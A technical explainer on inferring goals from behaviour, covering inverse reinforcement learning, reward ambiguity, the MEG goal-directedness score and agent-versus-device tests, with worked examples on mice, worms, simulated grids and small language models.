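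Cycles need a similar breakdown, because a single average hides how serious they are. When a model values outcomes about equally, its choices among them often form cycles by chance, so these cycles are weak evidence of incoherence. A cycle among three clear preferences is much more serious.

Researchers usually report stability under rewording as a correlation, which can make the utilities look more stable than they are. If the utilities follow a bell curve and two wordings give utilities with a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of pairs still change order. At 0.95, about 10% do. A report is therefore more useful if it also states how many preferences reversed and how many of those were clear to begin with. It should count reversals in the same way for changes in the order of the options, the labels, the presence of a neutral answer and the role that the prompt assigns.

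The last figure measures how well a model's stated preferences match its behaviour on the same outcomes. If a model prefers translating to sorting in 90% of direct questions, researchers can give it a list of jobs that includes both, without specifying an order or mentioning preferences. They can then compare the 90% with the share of runs in which the model starts with the translation.

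## Inferring a goal from sequences of actions

An experimenter can ask a language model to choose between two written outcomes, such as a horse and a kayak, but can only watch what a lapwing does. Most of the lapwing's actions matter because of what they lead to. For example, leaving its nest to lure a dog away gains it nothing unless the dog follows. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from such sequences of actions a reward function that would explain them.

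In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by inferring the reward function from observed behavior (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Ng and Russell hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines reward functions that nobody knows how to write down, such as one for scrambling an egg, according to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

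In the basic version, the observer knows the states, the actions and the chances of moving between states, and also knows the agent's policy π. They look for rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on under which no other policy π′ would do better:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π] ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π′] for every π′

Here E means the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

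A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, as does a utility function that scores every outcome equally. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. The observer has to limit the size of the rewards, since doubling them all doubles the margin. The all-zero reward has a margin of zero, so this method rejects it whenever another reward makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives.

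The margin rule works poorly for agents that make mistakes. It assumes the observed behaviour is clearly better than every alternative, but real behaviour is noisy and often responds to things the observer left out.

### Fitting an imperfect agent

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, a version for imperfect agents. It assumes that the agent usually takes good routes, sometimes slightly worse ones, and rarely terrible ones. If the result of each action is certain, the probability of a route is proportional to e^(total reward). The resulting policy is the most random one that matches the observed averages, so it adds no pattern that isn't needed to match them. MEG, the goal-directedness score mentioned earlier, adapts this method.

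Imagine a mouse on a grid of four cells, with a wall between the burrow and the water.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Burrow | Water |
| Bottom | Start | Path |

The mouse makes two moves on each trip. It first goes up to the burrow or right to the path. From the burrow it can stay put or return to the start, and from the path it can go up to the water or return to the start. Only one of these four routes reaches the water. In 20 trips, the mouse reaches it 12 times. (The mouse is invented.)

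The observer supplies the map, the record of trips and a list of features that the reward may depend on. Here the only feature is reaching the water, and the output is a single number w, the reward for reaching it. The three other routes earn nothing, so the chance of reaching the water is e^w / (e^w + 3).

The program starts with a guess for w, calculates how often a mouse with that reward would reach the water, and compares the result with the real 60%. It raises w if the prediction is too low and lowers it if the prediction is too high, in this example by four times the difference.

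| Round | w | Predicted | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.001 |

On a larger grid the program can't list every route. It works backwards from the last move instead, giving each cell a value V that depends on what the mouse can do next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the available actions, and s′ is the next cell. If an action can lead to several cells, V(s′) becomes an average. With w = 1.5 and γ = 1, the path has a value of 1.70 and the burrow 0.69. The model therefore predicts that the mouse will go right on 73% of first moves and then continue to the water 82% of the time, which gives the observed 60%.

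The fit used only the number of visits to the water, so the observer can test it against the mouse's first moves. It predicts that the mouse first goes right on about 15 of the 20 trips. If the mouse went right on all 20 but turned back on eight, a simple liking for water would be a poor explanation. Something near the water may have frightened the mouse.

Even a good fit doesn't explain why the mouse misses the water on 40% of trips. Rawat and Rust show that economists developed nearly the same mathematics independently but interpreted it differently. In the economists' models, the agent always chooses what is best for it, and its choices look random only because the observer can't see everything it responds to. Other researchers treat the randomness as error. The formula fits both a mouse that makes mistakes and one that avoids the water because it smells a cat, so it doesn't measure how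 competent the agent is.

Inverse reinforcement learning still predicts behaviour well in some settings. Ziebart's team applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, predicted routes left out of the fit with nearly 80% accuracy. In 2024 a team working on Google Maps fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But recommending good routes doesn't require knowing why drivers like them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates this kind of use from trying to learn what an agent really wants, which is much harder.

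### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data, IRL may leave many possible goals. Suppose an animal can go from its nest to a pond through a tunnel or straight across a field. The observer takes one reward function R that fits its behaviour and builds another, R′, by the formula

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any number the observer likes to assign to each state. This is called potential shaping. The table uses γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2 for the nest, 10 for the tunnel and 0 for the pond, where the trip ends.

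| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nest to tunnel | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Tunnel to pond | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Nest to pond across the field | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 6 |

Under R, the tunnel route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the field route 8. Under R′, they are worth 7 and 6. Each total falls by 2, the potential of the nest, because every other potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The tunnel route is better by 1 in both cases, but the two goals sound quite different. Under R, the tunnel is only a way to reach the pond, whereas under R′ the animal likes entering the tunnel and gains nothing by going on to the pond.

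An animal that makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than a perfect one. A perfect animal would always take the tunnel, whether it was better by 1 or by 100. Under the maximum-entropy model, an animal takes the tunnel 73% of the time when it is better by 1, so an observer can infer the difference from how often the animal takes it. But R and R′ still predict the same frequencies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate explain that the standard noisy models leave only two ambiguities once the noise level is fixed. One is shaping, and the other is how an action's reward is split among its possible results, given the same average. Neither changes the ranking of policies in the original environment.

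Shah's recipe also has a version for noisy agents. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. The animal would then get −0.31 for choosing the tunnel and −1.31 for choosing the field. These rewards again differ by 1 and fit the behaviour perfectly, but they only restate it.

Counting the unknowns shows why this happens. On a grid with 25 cells and five actions, a reward for each action in each cell requires 25 × 5 = 125 numbers. The policy supplies only 25 × 4 = 100 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the five actions in each cell must add up to 1. This leaves 25 numbers undetermined, one for each potential the observer is free to choose.

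The choice between R and R′ matters once conditions change. If the animal becomes impatient and γ falls to 0.5, R favours the field by 8 to 5, while R′ still favours the tunnel by 7 to 6.

### Trading goals against abilities

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the observer can still infer without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts.

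At least three explanations fit an animal that always takes the tunnel:

- It has the reward R and is rational. The routes are worth 9 and 8, and it takes the better one.
- It has the reward −R and is anti-rational. The routes are worth −9 and −8, and it takes the worse one.
- It has no goal. Its planner ignores rewards and always outputs "take the tunnel".

Any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't identify an agent's reward function. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. New environments don't help either, because a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves the same as a rational agent with reward R in every environment.

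Scientists would normally use simplicity to choose between these explanations, since an animal that tries to stay thirsty and always fails seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn the program for the rational animal into one for the anti-rational animal by adding two minus signs, or into one with no goal by running it, storing the resulting policy as a fixed rule and setting the reward to zero. Both changes add only a few characters in any reasonable programming language, so neither explanation is much more complicated than the sensible one.

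For people, the sensible explanation may even be the longer one, because it has to state exactly how irrational a person is and in which situations. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that a true account of human goals and biases contains a lot of information that can't be obtained from behaviour. They present this as a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

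The shortest-program test of goal-directedness also can't distinguish an agent that maximises R from one that minimises −R, because the calculation is the same for both.

People still agree fairly often about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Assuming that an agent does better than chance by its own standards rules out the anti-rational explanation. Zoologists have independent reason to assume this about a lapwing, because birds that were bad at protecting their eggs left fewer descendants. There is less reason to assume it about an unfamiliar AI system, which may be very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

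### A wrong model of the agent's mistakes

A more realistic observer assumes that the agent is imperfect in a particular way, but if that assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too. For instance, most IRL methods use a constant discount factor, but people tend to be especially impatient about the near future.

Suppose someone values a sum of money at its amount divided by one more than the number of days they must wait for it. They prefer £60 today to £100 tomorrow, because £100 tomorrow is worth 100/2 = 50. But they prefer £100 in eleven days to £60 in ten, because 100/12 = 8.3 and 60/11 = 5.5. A constant daily discount factor d would have to be below 0.6 to explain the first choice and above 0.6 to explain the second. An observer who assumes constant discounting would therefore have to attribute the choices to random error or conclude that the person's goal had changed, even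 though the right formula explains both choices by a single goal of getting more money sooner.

Skalse and Abate studied how much such errors can affect the inferred reward function. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. Getting the agent's noise level wrong does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to new states, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

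The example of the animal and the pond shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter so much. Raising the tunnel's potential from 10 to 1,000 gives a reward of 898 for entering the tunnel, −990 for going on to the pond, and 6 for crossing the field. With γ = 0.9, the tunnel route is worth 898 − 891 = 7, so these rewards explain the behaviour as well as R does. But if the animal's real discount factor is 0.91, the same rewards make the tunnel route worth 898 − 900.9 = −2.9, which is less than the 6 for crossing the field. The observer would then have inferred a goal that the animal works against by taking the tunnel.

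These worst cases require large rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate discuss excluding them by considering only small or simple reward functions, but this fails if the true reward function is not among those considered. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the agent caused large errors but better models reduced them. So improving the model of the agent is worthwhile even if it can't guarantee the right answer.

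### What narrows the answer

Observing the agent in several environments helps to distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Suppose a rockfall blocks the tunnel, so that an animal that heads into it ends up back at the nest. If the observer has recorded a reward for each action, the field is now the better choice under R. Under R′, the animal would collect 7 every time it headed for the tunnel, worth 70 in total if it kept trying forever, against 6 for the field. Its next few trips would show which of the two reward functions fits its behaviour.

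Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this approach in 2016. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary, observing a perfect agent under every possible set of transition probabilities determines its reward except for the scale and zero point. For noisy agents, Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Both results require that the goal stays the same and the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions.

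Economists often narrow the set of possible rewards by fixing the reward for one action in each state. In a study of people reading serial fiction one episode at a time, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, which supplies the one missing number for each state. If the assumption is wrong, the fitted rewards will still match the behaviour perfectly, so the fit cannot reveal the error.

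When researchers know which biases an agent might have, they can estimate those biases along with its goal. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for the kind of impatience in the money example. They avoided the problem that arises when any planner is allowed by naming the possible biases beforehand. Learning the biases from data without such a list has proved difficult.

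An agent's beliefs raise a similar problem. A mouse that runs down an empty corridor may like the corridor, or it may expect to find water there. Rawat and Rust describe a case where researchers could infer beliefs because the goal was clear. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game when they serve, so researchers could use the direction of their serves to estimate how they thought each direction would affect their chances. When neither the goal nor the beliefs are known, researchers can estimate them together only by making further assumptions, such as that the agent's beliefs match how often each outcome actually occurs.

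### Worms, mice and a simulated grid

In 2018 Yamaguchi and colleagues applied IRL to the same species of worm that chose between bacterial foods, this time crawling on a surface that was warmer at one end. Fed worms seek the temperature at which they grew up, while starved worms avoid it. Fitting the fed worms' behavior required both the temperature and how fast it was changing, while temperature alone was enough for starved worms. The model for fed worms distinguished two patterns of movement, heading for a particular temperature and following a line of constant temperature.

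Some independent evidence supports these results. Biologists already knew that fed and starved worms have opposite preferences and that worms follow lines of constant temperature, and the method found both behaviors. Applying the method to worms that lacked heat-sensing neurons also connected the inferred strategies to the animal's anatomy.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) allowed the goal to change over time. They studied mice exploring a maze and modeled the reward as a weighted combination of a few fixed maps of the maze, with weights that drift from moment to moment. A map that rewards the water spout might gain weight as a mouse gets thirsty, while a map that rewards home might gain weight later. They fitted the model to two groups of mice, only one of which was short of water. A reward for reaching water should matter much more to the thirsty group, so comparing the groups provides a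 check on the result.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show how much data it can take to detect changes in an agent's reward function. They simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid, where it could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put at each of 50 steps. Its reward function changed at five random moments, and their algorithm looked for the explanation with the fewest changes. The score for agreement between the inferred and true timing is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

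| Data | Average number of changes found | Agreement with the true timing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 runs | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 runs | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With less data, the agent appeared to have a steadier goal than it did. The test was demanding because the reward for every cell and action was random. But laboratories can't film a mouse 200,000 times, so studies of real animals need stronger assumptions, such as a small number of maps.

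In a second experiment, the simulated reward depended only on a home cell and a water cell, with weights that drifted over time. Shehab and colleagues' method recovered both reward maps clearly, while Ashwood and colleagues' method, using much less data, gave noisier ones. Many pairs of maps fit equally well, so Shehab's team lined up their maps with the true ones before comparing them. This shows that the method found the right family of maps. With a real mouse, there are no true maps to line up with, so the researcher has to decide which map in that family to call "home".

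The recovered rewards also predicted behaviour well when the team added walls to the grid. The earlier method did worse there than assuming the agent would keep its old policy.

### Recovering the training objectives of language models

Language models are a useful test of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because researchers can train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from what the model writes. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) did this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each model learned to write less toxic text from a classifier that gave such text higher rewards.

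They then compared the trained model's non-toxic answers with the original model's toxic answers to the same prompts. Their program fitted a reward function to score the non-toxic answer higher in each pair, with a double penalty for scoring it lower. The paper's abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but its detailed results list 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

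These figures show that the recovered rewards detect toxicity well, but they don't show that the method recovered the training reward. The recovered rewards slightly outperformed the original classifier at matching the human labels, whereas an exact copy would have made the same mistakes as the classifier. The researchers also sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic before fitting, so the input already contained much of what the method was supposed to infer.

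*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) relied less on labels. For each of 20,000 prompts, the researchers took one answer from before training and one from after, and assumed that the later answer was better. The method emphasizes pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One version finds these pairs using only its own scores, and another also uses toxicity labels. The table gives results for a model with 410 million parameters. The F1 score measures how well the recovered reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, with a maximum of 1. The distance compares the recovered reward's scores with those of the true reward, and 0 means that they match apart from scale and zero point.

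| Maximum-entropy method | F1 score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra attention, using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra attention, using its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was further from the true reward than the standard method. This version has the smallest distance according to the paper's text, but not according to its table. As a rough guide, two unrelated sets of scores that each followed a bell curve would be about 1.4 apart, so all three methods partly recovered the true reward, but none came close to recovering it exactly.

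Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints reduce the number of reward functions that fit, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily closer to the real reward. The trained model will sometimes happen to give the more toxic of the two answers, and a method that always ranks the trained model's answer higher will then move away from the real reward.

After the original model was retrained with the recovered rewards, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% using rewards from standard IRL and 4% using the true reward. The recovered reward is therefore useful for reducing toxicity. But many different reward functions would have a similar effect, so the result is weak evidence that this one matches the true reward in other respects.

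Both teams worked with models of at most 410 million parameters, and Patel and colleagues describe testing models above 70 billion as a necessary next step. Each reward function they recovered scores a single answer as a whole, so the results provide little evidence about systems that work for hours on one task. Both teams also knew that the hidden objective concerned toxicity, so they knew which prompts to use. Someone auditing a model with an unknown objective would first have to find situations in which that objective affects what the model does.

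## Scoring how well the best-fitting goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function for any behaviour. If the mouse on the four-cell grid had chosen its moves by tossing a coin, it would have reached the water on about a quarter of its trips, and the program would have put the reward for water near zero. That result is easy to interpret because there is only one feature. With a hundred features and only a few trips, most features would get some reward by chance, and an observer could mistake the list for a subtle goal. The observer therefore needs a separate score for how much better the inferred goal predicts the mouse's moves than the assumption that it has no goal.

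### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging goals by how well they predict behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he discussed systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He calls this approach to prediction the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online explainer, quotes his procedure. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

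According to the abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that people can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". An observer can therefore ask whether something has a goal without examining how it works inside.

The intentional stance should be compared with plainer descriptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the network inside the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants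 to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett adds that attributing a goal is useful when it unifies behaviours that have no mechanism in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and he doubts that physiology would reveal what those behaviours share. By that standard, there is little reason to say that a thermostat wants anything, since one switch accounts for all it does, and much more reason to say that the lapwing does, since it feigned injury in front of a dog and dived at a sheep.

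### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

To turn Dennett's idea into a score, an observer has to specify exactly what a goal predicts and what to compare that prediction with. Matt MacDermott and colleagues did this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which introduced MEG. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of cells, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time.

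The observer first chooses the decision variables, which are what the agent may be deciding, and the target variables, which are what its goal may be about. Here the decision is whether to go left or right, and the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese. The utility function being tested gives 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

A perfectly rational mouse with this utility function would get the cheese every time, so a single miss would refute that prediction. MEG allows for mistakes by making a separate prediction for each possible level of success. At each level, it borrows the idea behind maximum-entropy IRL and uses the most random policy that achieves that level. For a single decision, these policies have the form

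P(action) = e^(β × expected utility of that action) / Σ e^(β × expected utility)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, at high β it nearly always goes to the cheese, and at negative β it tends to avoid it. For longer tasks, MEG uses the same backwards calculation as maximum-entropy IRL.

The observer then finds the β that best predicts the mouse. Each prediction's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did. The best β here is ln 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. Its accuracy is

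0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A prediction that gives each direction a probability of one half has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference between the two:

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, with an accuracy of 0, and would score the maximum of 0.69.

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
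| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott's team accepts this because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Anyone who objects can make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

The score also measures the evidence for the best prediction over coin tossing. If the mouse goes towards the cheese on 16 of 20 moves, the best prediction gives that sequence about 47 times the probability that coin tossing does, because e^(20 × 0.193) ≈ 47. But the observer chose β after seeing the moves, which raises the score slightly. A mouse that tossed coins would score about 0.026 on average over 20 moves instead of 0. This bias shrinks as the record of moves grows, but the paper's description of the estimate as unbiased overlooks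 it.

Fitting β also makes the scale of the utility function irrelevant. If the observer fixed β at 1, the predictive accuracy for a mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. The mouse would seem to want the cheese more only because the observer had written the same preference in larger numbers.

MEG measures only the regularity that the goal explains. Suppose a mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right but goes the correct way only 60% of the time when it is on the left. The mouse succeeds 80% of the time overall and scores 0.19. An observer who knew about the difference between the sides could predict its behaviour well enough to score 0.36 above chance. The difference of about 0.17 comes from a pattern that wanting cheese doesn't explain.

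Scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because each decision adds to the maximum score. For example, ten moves with four options each give a maximum of 10 × ln 4 ≈ 13.9.

### When the utility function is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they keep the target variables, consider a class of utility functions over them, and report the highest MEG in that class. For the mouse, there are only three cases: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. All other utility functions over that target are rescaled versions of these.

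On a larger grid, the class of utility functions might be every function that a small neural network can compute from the agent's position. A program then adjusts the network's weights and β together, in small steps that improve the prediction. When the utility function is fixed and only β varies, accuracy has a single peak, which these steps will find. With a neural network, accuracy can have many peaks, and the program may stop at a low one.

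The search gives only a lower bound on the true score, which is the maximum over the whole class of utility functions. The program can't rule out a better function than the ones it has tried. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, which may only mean that the search went badly. This assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy. If the observer has only a short record of the agent's moves, a flexible network can fit chance patterns in it, and the score may be too high.

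### The CliffWorld experiments

The team tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but made a certain share of its moves at random.

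| Share of random moves | Score for the real reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fell towards zero as the agent became more random, as they should. The large gap between the columns is more surprising. It probably arises because MEG's predictions make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. A prediction can then match the agent's poor total reward only by making mistakes common everywhere. The search can avoid this by finding a utility function that penalises the cliff less. A clumsy agent may therefore get a low score for its true goal.

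In the second experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy, and the team made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the real reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first row illustrates the lower bound. The network should be able to represent the real reward at least closely, so a perfect search would have scored about 37.8 or more, but the actual search averaged 34.3.

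The score for the real reward fell as the task got easier, apart from a small rise at the end, while the score for the best goal found stayed high. A mouse that always enters the first of four doors shows how this can happen. If there is cheese behind that door only, the goal of getting cheese predicts the mouse's choice perfectly and scores ln 4 = 1.39. If there is also cheese behind the second door, the most random mouse that always gets cheese would use each of those two doors half the time, so the score drops to 0.69. With cheese behind all four doors, the score is 0. But the goal "enter the first door" scores 1.39 in every case.

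The agent in CliffWorld likewise kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its real reward function did. MacDermott's team regards the narrower goal as stronger evidence of goal-directedness because fewer policies do well on it. That is reasonable as a claim about prediction, but the goal found by the search includes a preference for the nearest squares that wasn't in the agent's reward function. A high score doesn't show that the agent has that preference, since a mouse that used the first door out of habit would score just as high.

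### Choosing what the goal may be about

MEG leaves the agent's own actions out of the target variables to avoid the trivial result that every policy perfectly serves some goal. If the observer includes them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The team therefore warns against scoring a language model on the text it produces, since that text is its actions.

Leaving out a relevant variable causes the opposite error. Suppose a robot always goes left or right as instructed, and each instruction is equally common. If the only target variable is where the robot ends up, no utility function predicts its moves better than chance, and its score is 0. Adding the instruction to the target variables raises the score to 0.69. Similarly, AI systems that do what users ask will look aimless to an observer who ignores the requests.

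In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to navigate grids to a goal square. Some grids had two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who considered only the goal square as a possible goal would have treated the two routes as equivalent and missed the key's influence on the model's choice.

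Even with sensible variables, MEG can't always distinguish what an agent wants as an end from what it wants as a means. MacDermott's team proves that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent's score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. This helps an observer who can't wait long, because an agent that steers towards next week's outcomes must also steer towards tomorrow's. But the observer still can't tell whether the animal from the earlier example wants to reach the pond or just likes its tunnel.

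In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. They then imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. If the target is whether it ends up in the hole, the mouse scores 0, as would the stone that craves cheese.

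The score does depend on the model the observer chooses. The MacDermott paper largely accepts this, since it describes MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides and says that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. But two observers who agree on the variables, the class of goals and the behaviour to be scored should get the same number, apart from differences in how well they search for the best-fitting goal. A report of a MEG score should therefore state those choices.

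The practical limits are harder to overcome. The observer must be able to try out different policies in the agent's environment, so a film of a wild lapwing isn't enough. The calculation may also take too much computing power in a large environment, and the team's experiments used only a small grid. Other agents make the calculation harder. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other expects. In general, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

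### Separating goals from ability

A low score may also come from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that MEG and similar measures don't separate the two. They propose measuring how fully an agent uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

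In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings. They test separately how accurately the model can measure a block when that is its only job, and then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's skill allowed 17 cm and it actually built 16 cm, it would score 0.5. (These heights are invented.)

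Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. However, combining several skills may itself be a skill, which testing them one at a time would miss. The method also requires a known goal, because a model skilfully pursuing something other than tall towers would get a low score.

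Arghal and colleagues found that the model's choices got worse as the grids grew larger and had more obstacles, which could come from weak planning or from not pursuing the goal. They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps. If the model walks the wrong way because it has misjudged where the goal is, a score based on behaviour alone would fall, but an observer with the map could see that the model was still pursuing the goal.

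### Agent or device

MEG compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random choice does, but many things without goals don't behave randomly. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns right at every wall is easy to predict without assuming it has a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare agents with devices, which react to what is in front of them.

They simulated a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of square it faces, which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some share of mistakes. The observer calculates the probability of the observed path under each hypothesis, averaging over all the rules or all the goals, and starts by assuming that the two hypotheses are equally likely.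 Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The table gives −ln of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
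| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 (before rounding) makes an agent e^6.85 ≈ 940 times as probable as a device. A triangle that takes the slow route to a balloon also counts as an agent, because reaching that balloon at all was difficult enough to outweigh the wasted steps.

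The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only because the observer allows for changes of goal. If the agent had to keep one goal throughout, its figure would be 92.1, and the triangle would count as a device. Orseau's team has to make frequent changes improbable, because an agent that could freely adopt a new goal at every step would fit almost any path.

The random path shows a weakness of considering only two hypotheses. The observer concludes with 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but choosing each move with a four-sided die would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. MEG would correctly give that path a score near zero, but it cannot detect when a simple reflex explains a path better than a goal does, so an observer could reasonably use both methods.

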